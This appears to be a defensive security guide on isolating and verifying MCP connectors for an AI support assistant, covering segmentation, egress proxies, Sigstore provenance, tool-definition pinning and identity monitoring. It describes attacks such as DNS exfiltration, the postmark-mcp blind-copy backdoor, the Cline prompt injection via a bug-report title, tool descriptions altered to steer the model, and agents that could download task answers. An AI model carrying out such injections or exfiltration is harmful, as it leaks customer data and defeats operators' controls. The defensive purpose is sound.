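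## Separating connectors on the network

Limiting a connector's tokens doesn't limit which machines it can contact. In case B, the hostile code in the mail connector can try to connect to everything else on the invented firm's network. Some attacks, such as exploiting an unpatched flaw, need no token. Segmentation divides a network so that each program can open only the connections it needs. Egress control limits the outside addresses a program may contact.

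### Counting the connections

Five of the firm's programs matter here: the assistant, the mail connector, the database connector, the customer database and the log store, which collects records of what the others do. On a flat network, where any program can contact any other, each of the five could open connections to the other four, for a total of 20. The support job needs only six:

- The assistant calls the mail connector and the database connector.
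- The database connector queries the customer database.
- The assistant and both connectors send entries to the log store.

A firewall can let the assistant open connections to the mail connector while blocking any that the mail connector tries to open to the assistant. The mail connector can still reply over a connection the assistant opened.

The firm can block the other 14 connections, or 70%. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) proposes a similar share as a general measure of segmentation, but counts each pair of machines once, regardless of direction. The firm needs six of its ten pairs, so it would score only 40%. The directed count is more useful for tracing an attack because it shows which connections hostile code could start.

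On the flat network, the hostile code in case B could contact all four other programs. With the six rules in place, the log store is the only one it can contact, though it can still reach the mail service outside the firm. Its replies to the assistant might also lead the assistant to misuse the database connector. The database already refuses the mail connector's certificate under mutual TLS, but the network rule also prevents the hostile code from attacking a flaw in the database's login software.

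### Setting up the separation

The work takes five steps:

1. List the connections each connector needs, inside and outside the organisation.
2. Deny all others.
3. Run each connector in its own sandbox, an environment that restricts its access to files, other programs and the network.
4. Send outbound traffic through a filtering proxy, a program that forwards only the requests its rules allow.
5. Keep logs where the connectors cannot alter them.

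The firm can first run each connector in a test environment and list the addresses it contacts. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that records the outbound web requests of MCP servers. The firm should run a version it trusts, because a poisoned version could add the attacker's address to the list. A short recording will also miss rarely used connections.

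A trial period can catch some of these omissions. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI models, describes a proxy that can log the requests it would deny without blocking them. Once the rules are active, the proxy returns a reason with each refusal, so tools fail immediately instead of waiting for a reply.

Most connectors need outside access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used AI to analyse the code of 296 popular MCP servers and found that 83.1% needed to make outgoing connections. The firm's database connector is an exception, so the firm can block all its outside access.

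#### Sandboxes

If two connectors share a machine without sandboxes, the machine's firewall rules usually apply to both. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) therefore recommends running every MCP server in its own container or virtual machine. Each should have read-only files except in named directories, limits on memory and processor use, and no credentials inherited from the host machine.

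Containers use fewer resources than virtual machines but share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Hostile code that exploits a kernel flaw could escape from a container and take over the host. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends virtual machines or similar isolation for this reason. It also warns that the scripts that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox.

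A poisoned package could also send data out during installation if the network rules are not yet in place. Bühler and colleagues' system, for example, downloads and installs a server's package before it applies those rules. The firm should install updates in a separate environment that contains no company data and can reach only the package registry.

#### The proxy and the logs

The NSA recommends a filtering proxy for MCP, with rules for specific web addresses and request methods. The firewall must block all other outbound traffic, including direct use of DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Otherwise, hostile code could put stolen data into a name under the attacker's domain and look it up, which would deliver the data to the attacker's DNS server. If the proxy looks up outside names itself, and only those on its allowlist, the connectors don't need outside DNS.

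The proxy must also block connections to internal machines, or hostile code could use it to get around the firewall. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a proxy that rejects an allowed name if it resolves to an internal address. In a public cloud, the firm should also block the proxy from the metadata address, where programs can obtain credentials for the machine's managed identity.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend isolating agents in areas with no write access to logs. But the firm's connectors have to send log entries, so the log store should let them add new entries but not change or delete old ones. It should also label each entry with the name in the sender's certificate, so that the mail connector can't write entries as the database connector.

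A poisoned connector can send false log entries or stop sending them, so the proxy, the firewall and the database should keep their own logs for investigators to compare with the connector's.

### What each kind of rule can check

| Rule based on | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Source and destination addresses, and the port | Which of several services at one address the connector is using |
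| Service identity | The names in both programs' certificates | Which operation the caller wants |
| Web domain | The name of the outside service | What the connector sends there, or which account it uses |
| Request | The method, path and content of each request | Whether a request that fits the rules is harmful |

Address rules work well inside the firm, which assigns the addresses itself, but outside services often change theirs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore calls address rules insufficient and recommends rules based on domain names. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's AI agents, lists changing addresses among the problems of maintaining its own rules.

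Identity rules can still allow more access than a service needs. *Meshlib* (2026) gives the example of a login service that needs two operations from a user-management service. If a rule lets the login service make any call to the user-management service, an attacker who takes over the login service can also create new users. A request-level rule would allow only the two operations.

The proxy must decrypt traffic to apply request-level rules. Otherwise, downloading a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both look like an encrypted connection to some address on port 443, as Joos and Pradel (2026) note in *AgentBouncer*. Their proxy decrypts each request to check its method, address and content.

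For the proxy to decrypt traffic, the connector has to trust the proxy's certificate. Anyone who takes over the proxy can then read every token and message that passes through it. Tokens tied to the connector's certificate also stop working, because the outside service no longer has a direct TLS connection with the connector. DPoP proofs still work because they travel inside the request.

Web proxies also usually can't interpret database queries, so the firm should use the database's own permissions to limit which tables and operations the database connector can use.

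### Data that leaves through an allowed service

The mail connector has to reach the mail service, so a domain rule must allow that connection. The hostile code in case B can then email customer data to the attacker. It could also log in to the attacker's own account at the same mail service and save the data there.

A request-level proxy can block the second method by removing any credential the connector sends and then adding the firm's mail token. *Who Grades the Agent?* uses a similar arrangement for requests to AI models, so that the agent never has a key it could use elsewhere. At the firm, this would also keep the hostile code from obtaining the mail token.

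The first method is harder to stop because the connector has to be able to send email. The proxy could allow messages only to customers with open tickets, but the attacker could open a ticket and become an allowed recipient. A limit on the number and size of messages to each customer would slow the theft without preventing it.

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested a related problem with MCP servers. Checks on each call's permissions could not detect sensitive text sent as an ordinary input to an authorised destination. Limits on a whole session stopped such leaks but also refused unrelated work. A better method gave the caller a reference to the sensitive text instead of the text itself, and the caller could pass that reference only to approved destinations. This wouldn't suit a support assistant that has to read a ticket to answer it.

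Even a read-only service may need detailed rules. The *Avalon-M1* team let coding agents download packages from a public registry, but the registry also held later versions of the programs the agents had to repair. The team had to block those packages so the agents couldn't download the answers.

### Why network separation doesn't stop case A

In case A, the thief's requests never cross the firm's network. The firm's firewall and proxy therefore cannot block or record them, and only controls at the ticket system can help.

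One such control, a source-address restriction, makes the ticket system accept the token only from listed addresses. Because the vendor runs the ticket connector, the list would contain the vendor's outbound addresses. A thief could not then use the token from their own computer, but could still use it from inside the vendor's systems if they still had access.

The restriction is weaker if the vendor's addresses are shared or change often. The firm might then have to allow a cloud provider's whole address range, and the thief could rent a machine within it. An outdated list could also lock out the real connector. If the firm runs its own gateway to hold the ticket token, as described earlier, the ticket system needs to accept only the gateway's fixed address.

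Source-address restrictions also help in case B. If the mail service accepts the mail token only from the firm's proxy, the attacker gains little by copying the token to another computer and has to keep working through the firm's network, where the proxy can limit and record each request.

### Grouping connectors or isolating each one

An organisation can group connectors by the sensitivity of their data or isolate each one. NSA suggests grouping them so that tools for public data are separate from tools for sensitive data. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains.

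At the firm, the mail connector, database connector and customer database all contain customer data, so they would belong in one group. If the firm allowed every connection within the group and kept the other rules, 11 of the 20 connections would be open.

| Design | Open connections | Programs the hostile mail connector can contact |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 20 | 4 |
| One group for customer data | 11 | 3 |
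| Every connector isolated | 6 | 1 |

Grouping barely helps in case B because the mail connector shares a group with the database. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) demonstrates a similar weakness on a network of three virtual machines. A firewall let one user, Alice, reach a protected server but blocked another, Bob. Their machines were in the same group, so an attacker using Bob's account could go through Alice's machine. All seven attacks reached the server. The paper's system, which enforces limits for each user, stopped all seven.

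Some systems check the whole chain of services behind a request. *eMicro* (2026) did this with less than a 1% loss of network speed. Its coverage was only 1.01 times that of rules for neighbouring services for chains of two connections, but 1,000 times for chains of six. The firm's longest chain has two connections, from the assistant to the database connector and from there to the database, so the firm would gain very little from such a system.

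#### Upkeep and broken integrations

Isolation requires more rules, and a connector can fail if its rules are out of date. If each connector needed a new outside address twice a year, an organisation with 20 isolated connectors would make 40 rule changes a year. Grouping connectors would avoid some of these changes, because another connector in the group might already be allowed to use the address.

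The available figures on how much legitimate work restrictions disrupt come from coding agents, which need a wider range of connections than a support connector. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with network access limited to 205 domains, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. The agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Network requests made up 90.5% of blocked actions, partly because agents kept retrying them.

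These losses are probably much higher than the firm should expect, because they combine the effects of all the restrictions and the researchers deliberately did not add the domains that particular tasks needed. The network rules alone made only one task impossible.

The firm has only two connectors to isolate, so it should isolate both. The mail connector comes from a public registry, so it shouldn't share a group with the customer database. An organisation with many connectors could group those that handle only public data and isolate any that run outside code or have powerful credentials.

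### Measured results from 2025 and 2026

In the most relevant test, Bühler and colleagues ran 15 malicious or vulnerable MCP servers, each in a container with access only to listed hosts, files and settings. The containers stopped nine attacks, including two in which a server secretly switched to an attacker's address. They didn't stop attacks that stayed within the permissions, such as instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers or abusing a permitted database connection.

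The containers added less than half a second to a server's start-up and an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less to each operation. If each of the firm's 20,000 daily calls involved one operation, the operation delays would total at most 12 seconds a day.

Joos and Pradel tested a stricter system on a coding agent. An AI model reviewed the agent's network requests and its calls to the operating system, except routine ones already covered by fixed rules or earlier decisions. Across 340 attacks, the success rate fell from 99.41% to 10.59%. The system caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail, but at that rate the firm would have 50 failures a day. The network proxy was only one part of the system, so the results don't show how much the proxy contributed.

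NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes attacks by the company's security testers on several AI agents. Strict rules on outbound network traffic slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable. But the testers could often still extract passwords and keys by getting the agent to include them in its chat replies. The post gives no success rates.

This is thin evidence for deciding how to separate connectors. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a July review, lists only one paper under network egress control. Most of the experiments above test systems the researchers built themselves, and none tests source-address restrictions. The main argument for segmentation is therefore that it removes connections, which an organisation can check on its own network.

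### Testing the rules

Davidovich and colleagues tested their restrictions before every run, including attempts to get around them, and discarded the environment if a required test failed. The firm can do the same whenever it starts a connector or changes a rule:

1. From each of the five programs' environments, try to contact the other four on both usual and unusual ports. Only the six listed connections should work. A large organisation can estimate its overall share of blocked pairs from a sample. Dube calculates that 97 random pairs give a result within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the network's size. A sample could miss a dangerous connection, so the organisation should still test every connection to and from its connectors.
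2. From the mail connector's sandbox, try to reach an unlisted website by name, by numerical address and from a second program that the connector starts. Then look up a name under a domain the tester controls. All the connections should fail, and no lookup should arrive at the tester's DNS server.
3. Ask the proxy for an internal machine, then for a forbidden operation at the mail service. Next, try to log in to a test account that belongs to someone else at the same service. The proxy should refuse the first two requests and should not pass on the test account's credential.
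4. Stop the proxy. The mail connector should lose its outside access instead of switching to a direct connection.
5. Use a test token for the ticket system from a computer outside the listed addresses. The ticket system should refuse it. If the token works, a thief could use it from there too.
6. Send a normal request through each connector. If it fails, the rules are too strict, and staff may be tempted to switch them off.
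7. Find the attempts from the first three tests in the firewall, DNS and proxy logs, with the correct time, source and destination. Then use the mail connector's credentials to try to change an entry, delete one and add one under the database connector's name. The log store should refuse all three.

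## Verifying connector code and tool definitions with signatures

Network rules limit what a compromised connector can contact once it is running. An organisation can also check each connector's package before installing it, to keep altered code from running. Similar checks can reveal changes to the tool definitions that a connector sends to the model.

### Digests, signatures and provenance

A file's digest, or fingerprint, changes if even one character of the file does. If the invented firm saves the digest of the mail connector package it reviewed, it can tell whether a later download is the same file, but the digest doesn't show who made the file.

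The publisher signs a file's digest, a hash of its contents, with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's holder signed that exact file. A software build with such a signature is called a signed artifact. The signature doesn't show how the publisher built the artifact, which could still contain code that isn't in the project's public source.

Provenance is a signed record of a package's source and build process, including the repository, the exact version of the source and the build job. A reviewer can use this record to find and read the source that went into the package.

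The firm should also pin each connector, which means recording an exact version and digest and installing nothing else. Many setup instructions for MCP servers use a command that downloads the newest version whenever the connector starts, so a poisoned release would run at the next restart without anyone at the firm having decided to update. The firm should pin the software libraries the connector uses for the same reason.

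### How Sigstore signs a package

Anyone who steals a long-lived signing key can sign anything with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, introduced provenance based on Sigstore in 2023, and Python's registry, PyPI, followed in 2024.

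For a new version of the mail connector, the process would be:

1. The project builds the package in an automated workflow on a service such as GitHub. The service gives the workflow a signed token that names the repository and the workflow.
2. The workflow creates a key pair and sends the public key, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow's identity. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
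4. The workflow signs a record containing the package's digest and provenance, then discards the private key.
5. It enters the signature and certificate in a public log, where anyone can read them and nobody can change them unnoticed.
6. The firm's installer computes the digest of the package it downloaded and compares it with the signed one. It also checks that the certificate names the expected repository and workflow, and that the log contains the entry.

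The certificate has usually expired by the time the firm installs the package, but the log's timestamp shows that the workflow signed the package while the certificate was valid. The project's maintainers can also watch the log for releases they didn't make.

Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own repository, so a valid signature means little unless the installer knows which name to expect in the certificate. That name includes the source's branch or version tag, which often changes between releases. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied 165 packages with at least two releases signed this way. A rule that compared the full name raised an alert for 75.8% of them, but ignoring the branch and tag lowered this to 13.9%. The firm should therefore pin the repository and workflow file, and accept any version tag.

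#### What SLSA's build levels add

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry framework that grades how hard it is to falsify a package's provenance.

| Build level | Requirement | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces a provenance record | Forge or edit the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Interfere with the build from another job on the same service |
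| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from the build's own steps | Change the source, or break into the build service |

These levels apply to the build, not to the source. A package with a malicious line in its source can still meet level 3.

### Refusing packages that fail

The firm can enforce these checks with a deployment rule. NSA recommends running MCP servers locally where possible and listing them in an internal registry, which is a good place for the rule. The firm's machines would install connectors only from that registry, and a package would enter it only if:

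- its digest is on the firm's approved list;
- its provenance names the expected repository and workflow;
- its build meets SLSA level 2 or higher;
- it is at least one day old.

Verification fails if the signature or log entry is missing. When a package passes, the firm registers the package's digest with the firm's identity system, so a package that bypassed the registry gets no workload identity at start-up.

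Such rules also block some legitimate software. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro tested it on the latest versions of 1,000 popular npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. The rule blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the others. One security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. When the firm needs such a fix, it should exempt that exact version, not the whole package.

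Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen publishing credentials to release 41 malicious versions. The pnpm rule flagged 17 of them and missed the other 24, because those packages had no earlier evidence to compare. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own evidence, since the rule checks only what kind of evidence is present. The firm's rule is stricter because it names the repository.

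The waiting period is simpler and would have stopped more of these attacks. Half of the malicious releases were online for about three hours or less, and refusing releases less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41. But a waiting period works only if someone else notices the problem first, and a connector with few users could stay compromised for much longer than a popular package. The firm also needs a way to waive the wait for an urgent security fix after someone has reviewed it.

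### The postmark-mcp package, September 2025

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. The security firm Koi found that the developer had copied Postmark's public code and that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to the developer's address. The messages still reached their recipients, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

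The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If both dates are right, the package was clean for only two days, although Koi presents it as a tool that had earned its users' trust over months.

Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is also a guess. It assumes 1,500 downloads a week, with 20% in active use, but The Hacker News counted only 1,643 downloads in total.

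Checking for the expected publisher would have stopped every version of the package. Postmark's *Security Alert* says the company had not published its MCP server on npm, so no package there could have had provenance from Postmark's release workflow. A rule that only checked whether the publisher had changed would have let version 1.0.16 through, because the same developer released every version.

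Pinning would have protected anyone who already had a clean version until they approved the update, and comparing the two versions would have shown the new line. Limits on outside addresses would not have helped, because the copies were sent through Postmark's own mail service.

The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from users' machines, where it could continue copying mail.

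### The Cline package, February 2026

Cline is an AI coding tool rather than a connector, but its command-line version is distributed through npm, as many connectors are. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0. The only change to the program's files was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, during Cline's installation. The altered version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026).

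Cline's *Post-mortem* describes how an attacker could have obtained the token. In December 2025, the company set up an AI model to sort incoming bug reports and allowed it to run commands. Anyone could file a bug report whose title tricked the model into running their own commands. Those commands could plant altered files in a cache shared with the nightly release job, which had access to the publishing tokens. SLSA level 3 rules out this kind of interference between builds.

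The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and made it public on 9 February, after Cline failed to act. Cline then began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the script didn't start its background service. But the thief could have published malicious code the same way.

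Version 2.3.0 of Cline had a valid npm signature, according to the registry records in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026). The signature gave no protection because npm signs whatever an authorised account uploads. However, the release's provenance was missing, and its publisher had changed from GitHub's automated workflow to an ordinary account. StepSecurity, which published Likhith's analysis, flagged the release after 14 minutes because of these differences.

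Requiring provenance from Cline's release workflow would have stopped version 2.3.0, and so would a one-day wait. pnpm's rule might not have, because it compares a stable release only with earlier stable releases, and the release with provenance that Plate shows is a nightly test build. Likhith reports that all earlier legitimate releases came from the automated workflow, but Cline's account suggests that provenance became standard only with version 2.4.0.

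Cline had set up trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases directly from a named workflow, but had not turned off publishing by token. It has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. The firm can ask the mail connector's maintainers whether they have done the same.

### Hostile code with a valid signature

A signature shows where a package came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the code is harmless. In 2024, for example, developers discovered a backdoor in XZ compression software releases that one of the project's maintainers had signed.

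Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a signed MCP tool that reads text from scanned documents. Hidden code in the tool kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and added it to a later request to the text-recognition service, which the tool was allowed to contact. The tool passed the signature checks and leaked data in all three trials. It also got past MCPGuard-Dynamic, a Meta defence that limits which files and addresses a tool can use. MCPGuard-Dynamic did block a direct transfer to an unlisted address every time.

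Aun and colleagues' own defence runs each call in fresh copies of the tool, and each copy receives only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs. But this defence would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the mail service was allowed to see the emails and the harm came from an instruction to send a copy to someone else. The researchers state that their system does not prevent harmful commands to permitted services.

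### Pinning tool definitions

Checking the package is not enough to protect tool definitions, because a server can change them while it is running. The public MCP registry doesn't keep a history of them either. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 72,606 version records there and found no tool definitions in any of them. The client therefore has to keep its own record:

1. When someone approves a connector, the client saves each tool's full definition, including descriptions nested inside the input format, and any general instructions from the server. It puts the fields in a fixed order and computes a digest of each definition.
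2. Each time the client connects and fetches the tool list, it computes the digests again before the model sees any of the text.
3. If a digest has changed, the client withholds that tool and shows a reviewer the old and new text side by side. The other tools continue to work.
4. If the reviewer accepts the change, the client saves the new digest.

The fixed order prevents false alarms when a server sends the same fields in a different sequence. The check has to run every time because a hostile server may wait before changing its description, as the server in the WhatsApp demonstration did.

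The client should compare each definition with the approved one, not with the last one it received. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes servers that gain powers in small steps, each of which looks minor, and servers that return to an older version with known flaws. An old definition can still have a valid signature, but its digest won't match that of the approved definition.

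To keep approvals manageable, the client can accept minor changes by rule, such as a corrected spelling of a tool's display title.

*ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers also sign their definitions and give each one a version number. The signature would show who wrote a definition, which a digest alone can't. A definition could also include a digest of the interface specification for the service behind the tool, so that a change to the specification would require a new version and new approval. But the provider supplies that digest, and a dishonest provider could leave it unchanged. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a registry that would store the public keys, signed definitions and change logs for such a scheme. The firm can compare digests now, without help from providers.

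A definition digest doesn't cover what the tool does. The line added to postmark-mcp changed the code that sent the mail and could have left the tool's definition unchanged.

#### Connectors that a vendor hosts

The firm never receives the ticket connector's code, so it has no package to verify. It can still pin the tool definitions, which the vendor's server has to send to the client.

The connector's web address can also be pinned, so that any change requires approval. Kraishan found that 370 of 8,900 servers with more than one published version (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but MCP doesn't notify existing clients when a server moves.

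The firm can ask the vendor how it checks its own releases and use the contract to require notice of changes. Signed provenance would show what the vendor built, but not whether the vendor's servers are running that version. Some hardware can produce a signed measurement of the running program, which would be better evidence, but the vendor has to offer this measurement.

The firm can also send the connector requests about test tickets and compare them with the ticket system's own log. If the connector was asked only to add a note and the log also shows an export, something is wrong. Hostile code could avoid detection by misusing only real tickets, so limits on the ticket token matter more when the firm can't check the connector's code.

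### Signing individual messages

Signatures can also protect the messages between a client and a connector. The NSA notes that MCP relies on an encrypted connection and cannot itself detect an altered message. The agency proposes signing messages and including an expiry time and data that lets the receiver recognise a repeated message.

This would prevent a replay, in which an attacker copies a genuine message and sends it again. Suppose a worker marks a ticket as resolved and the customer then reopens it. An attacker who had copied the worker's request from a proxy or a message queue could resend it and close the ticket again. The connector would accept the request if it contained a bearer token that was still valid. *MCP-38* lists replay among MCP's threats because the protocol has no built-in nonce, a number that a sender uses only once.

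With signed messages, the assistant would add the connector's name, a random number and an expiry time 60 seconds ahead, then sign the whole message. The connector would reject any message that had expired, had an invalid signature or contained a number it had already received. It would need to store each number only until the message expired, or about 14 numbers at a time at the firm's average of 14 calls a minute.

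DPoP gives partial protection, but its proofs don't cover a request's contents, so an attacker who controls a proxy could change which ticket the request refers to. A signature over the whole request would reveal the change.

Message signatures don't help if the attacker controls the assistant, because the assistant will sign the attacker's requests. They also don't prevent accidental repeats. If the connector's reply gets lost, the assistant may sign a new request for the same action, and the connector may carry it out twice.

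Both sides have to support the same signature format, so the firm could start with the two connectors it runs. But signing adds little there if the assistant connects to them directly over mutual TLS. It is more useful where messages pass through proxies or wait in queues.

### The trust placed in a running service

Provenance checks examine the package, but the organisation depends on a running service whose settings, credentials and operators can all change after the check. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of live MCP servers, argues that only active testing can show whether a server enforces authentication and whether its tools behave consistently. Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another.

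The objection is right about detection, and it is strongest for vendor-hosted connectors. For these, the firm should put most of its effort into limiting tokens and monitoring the outside system.

But provenance checks prevent some attacks on connectors the firm runs itself. They stop a thief who can publish under a project's name but can't control its build, as in the Cline case. They also make live testing more useful, because a firm that knows exactly which code is running can investigate strange behaviour by running the same code in isolation, and can rule out an unnoticed update as the cause.

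### What studies of MCP packages found

There is no good estimate of how many MCP packages have signatures. Kraishan describes signing and provenance as largely absent from the MCP ecosystem but does not measure how common they are. The closest figures are Santos-Grueiro's for npm as a whole, where 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had signed provenance. Both samples included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years.

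The lower figure is probably the better guide to MCP servers, most of which are little known. Half of those in Kraishan's study had at most one star on GitHub. If only a quarter of connectors have provenance, a strict rule would exclude the rest. The firm could still use an excluded connector by reviewing its source, building the package itself and signing the result.

Researchers have found many flaws in MCP servers but little clearly malicious content. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries. Among servers from four of those registries, their scanner found 833 with exploitable vulnerabilities and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. A vulnerability is usually a mistake, so the 833 figure is not a count of malicious servers.

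Kraishan counted 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. None contained the kind of blatant hidden instructions to the model that researchers had used in demonstrations. Kraishan calculates, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.03% of servers contain them. But the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, and the limit would be about 0.09% if only those were counted.

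This limit covers only overt instructions, because the scanner could miss disguised ones and wasn't designed to find code like the extra line in postmark-mcp. The census also leaves out any malicious servers that had already disappeared from the registry.

Besides postmark-mcp, another confirmed case is the package @postman/postman-mcp-server. In November 2025, a self-spreading attack on npm put token-stealing code into it, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public software vulnerability database. The two known cases show that attackers have used both a fake package and a compromised one, but they are too few to estimate how often such attacks happen.

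### Case B with two different attackers

In case B, the checks have very different effects depending on who poisoned the mail connector's update.

| Check | Thief with a stolen publishing token | Malicious maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and digest | Blocks the update until the firm approves it | The same |
| Provenance from the expected workflow | Refuses the package | Accepts the package |
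| One-day wait | Works if someone discovers the theft within a day | Works only if someone notices the hostile code within a day |
| Review of source changes | Not needed, because the package has already failed | May find the hostile code |
| Test email | Not needed | May reveal an extra recipient |

Suppose a thief steals the publishing token and uploads a new version of the connector. The firm's update job downloads it, finds no provenance from the project's workflow and rejects it. The old version keeps running, and the hostile code never gets access to the mail token. If the thief adds a Sigstore signature from another repository, the package still fails because the certificate names that repository instead of the project's.

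The thief could get past the rule by taking over the project's own release workflow. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published this way. The firm can't detect such a takeover any more easily than it can detect a malicious maintainer.

Suppose the maintainer adds a line that sends a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The usual workflow builds and signs the package, so the digest, certificate and log entry all match. The package could even meet SLSA level 3. The provenance identifies the exact source used, and a reviewer who compared it with the approved version would see the new line. With one update a month and an hour per review, the firm would spend 12 hours a year on this. Changes to the connector's libraries would take longer to review, and a careful attacker could disguise the code.

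The firm can also run the update in isolation, send a message to a test mailbox and look for extra recipients in the mail service's records. The hostile code might not act until later, so one clean test doesn't prove much. A permanent limit would be more reliable. The support assistant doesn't need blind copies, so the proxy in front of the mail service can refuse any message that has one. This would stop the attack even if every earlier check missed it, although the maintainer could try another method, such as sending a separate email.

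### Offering an altered package and an altered definition

The firm can test its checks in a test environment that has the same rules as the real one:

1. Change one harmless character in the approved mail connector package and offer it under the same version number. The installer should refuse it because the digest is wrong.
2. Add the altered package's digest to the approved list, and offer the package again without provenance. The installer should still refuse it, as it would a package from someone who had stolen the publishing token.
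3. Build and sign the altered package in a different repository. Its Sigstore signature will be valid, but the installer should refuse the repository's name.
4. Offer a genuine, approved update. If the installer refuses it, the rule is too strict and staff may look for ways around it.
5. Connect a test server, approve its tools and call one of them twice. Then change one word in that tool's description. When the client next fetches the list, it should withhold the tool, show the reviewer both versions and send none of the new text to the model.
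6. Approve the change, then switch the server back to the old description. The client should withhold the tool again. Restore the approved description with its fields in a different order, and the tool should work without another approval.
7. If the firm signs messages, copy a valid one and send it again within 60 seconds, then once more after it has expired. The connector should refuse both copies. Change the ticket number in a new message without signing it again, and the connector should refuse that too.

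## Watching connector identities for misuse

Some attacks get past every check an organisation makes before a connector runs. A malicious maintainer can sign hostile code, and the thief in case A never touches the invented firm's software. To detect these attacks, the firm has to monitor each connector's identity for calls that the connector's legitimate work wouldn't produce.

### Records needed to reconstruct a call

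An investigator should be able to work out who asked for a call, which program made it and what came back. No single log contains all of this:

| Record | Assistant's log | Connector's log | Outside system's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and task | Both | The user, if the token names one | Often neither |
| Connector identity | Which connector it called | Its own | The account or application behind the token |
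| Tool and parameters | Both | Both | The operation and the records it touched |
| Source address | The worker's | The assistant's | The connector's, or a thief's |
| Token identifier | The token for the connector | Both tokens | The token for the outside system |
| Result | What the model received | What the outside system returned | What the caller read or changed |

MCP doesn't guarantee these records. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, point out that the protocol requires no audit logging of tool calls.

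The assistant can link the three logs by giving each request a random number, which the connector passes on if the outside system accepts it. Otherwise, investigators have to match entries by time, operation and record, so the systems' clocks must agree. The token identifier should be a serial number or a keyed hash, never the token itself.

Organisations often don't log what a request returned. After a 2023 breach of its customer support system, the login company Okta manually recreated the reports that the attacker had run, and found that the attacker had downloaded one with names and email addresses (Bradbury, 2023, *October Customer Support Security Incident*). If each log entry includes the number of records and the names of the fields returned, investigators can see more quickly what an attacker took.

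In case A, only the ticket system can log the thief's calls, because they bypass the assistant and the connector. In case B, the firm can't rely on the poisoned connector's own log, so it needs the records of its proxy and the mail service. When hostile text steers the assistant, all three logs contain matching records of the call.

### Five signals and how to compute them

A signal is a measurable sign that a call may be a misuse of the connector's identity. The firm can compute most signals by comparing each connector's current activity with its past activity.

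The firm keeps a list of the addresses each identity has used in the past 90 days and flags any **new source address**. If a vendor's addresses change often, the firm can compare the owner of the address range instead. Like a source-address restriction that allows a whole cloud provider, this check misses an attacker who uses the same provider.

**Unusual volume.** The firm calculates a score by subtracting the usual count from the current one and dividing by the standard deviation (the usual variation). A score above 3 is rare enough to flag. Suppose the ticket connector usually makes 300 writes a day, with a standard deviation of 30. An attacker who adds 100 writes produces a score of 3.3. The same 100 writes would increase the assistant's total of 20,000 calls by only 0.5%, so the firm should count separately for each connector and operation, and preferably for each hour of the day. It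 should also count records, because a few large queries can copy every ticket.

**The first use of a permission** can signal misuse. The firm records which operations each connector identity has performed and flags any new one. Legitimate but rare jobs, such as a yearly export, will also be flagged, so the connector's owner should announce them in advance.

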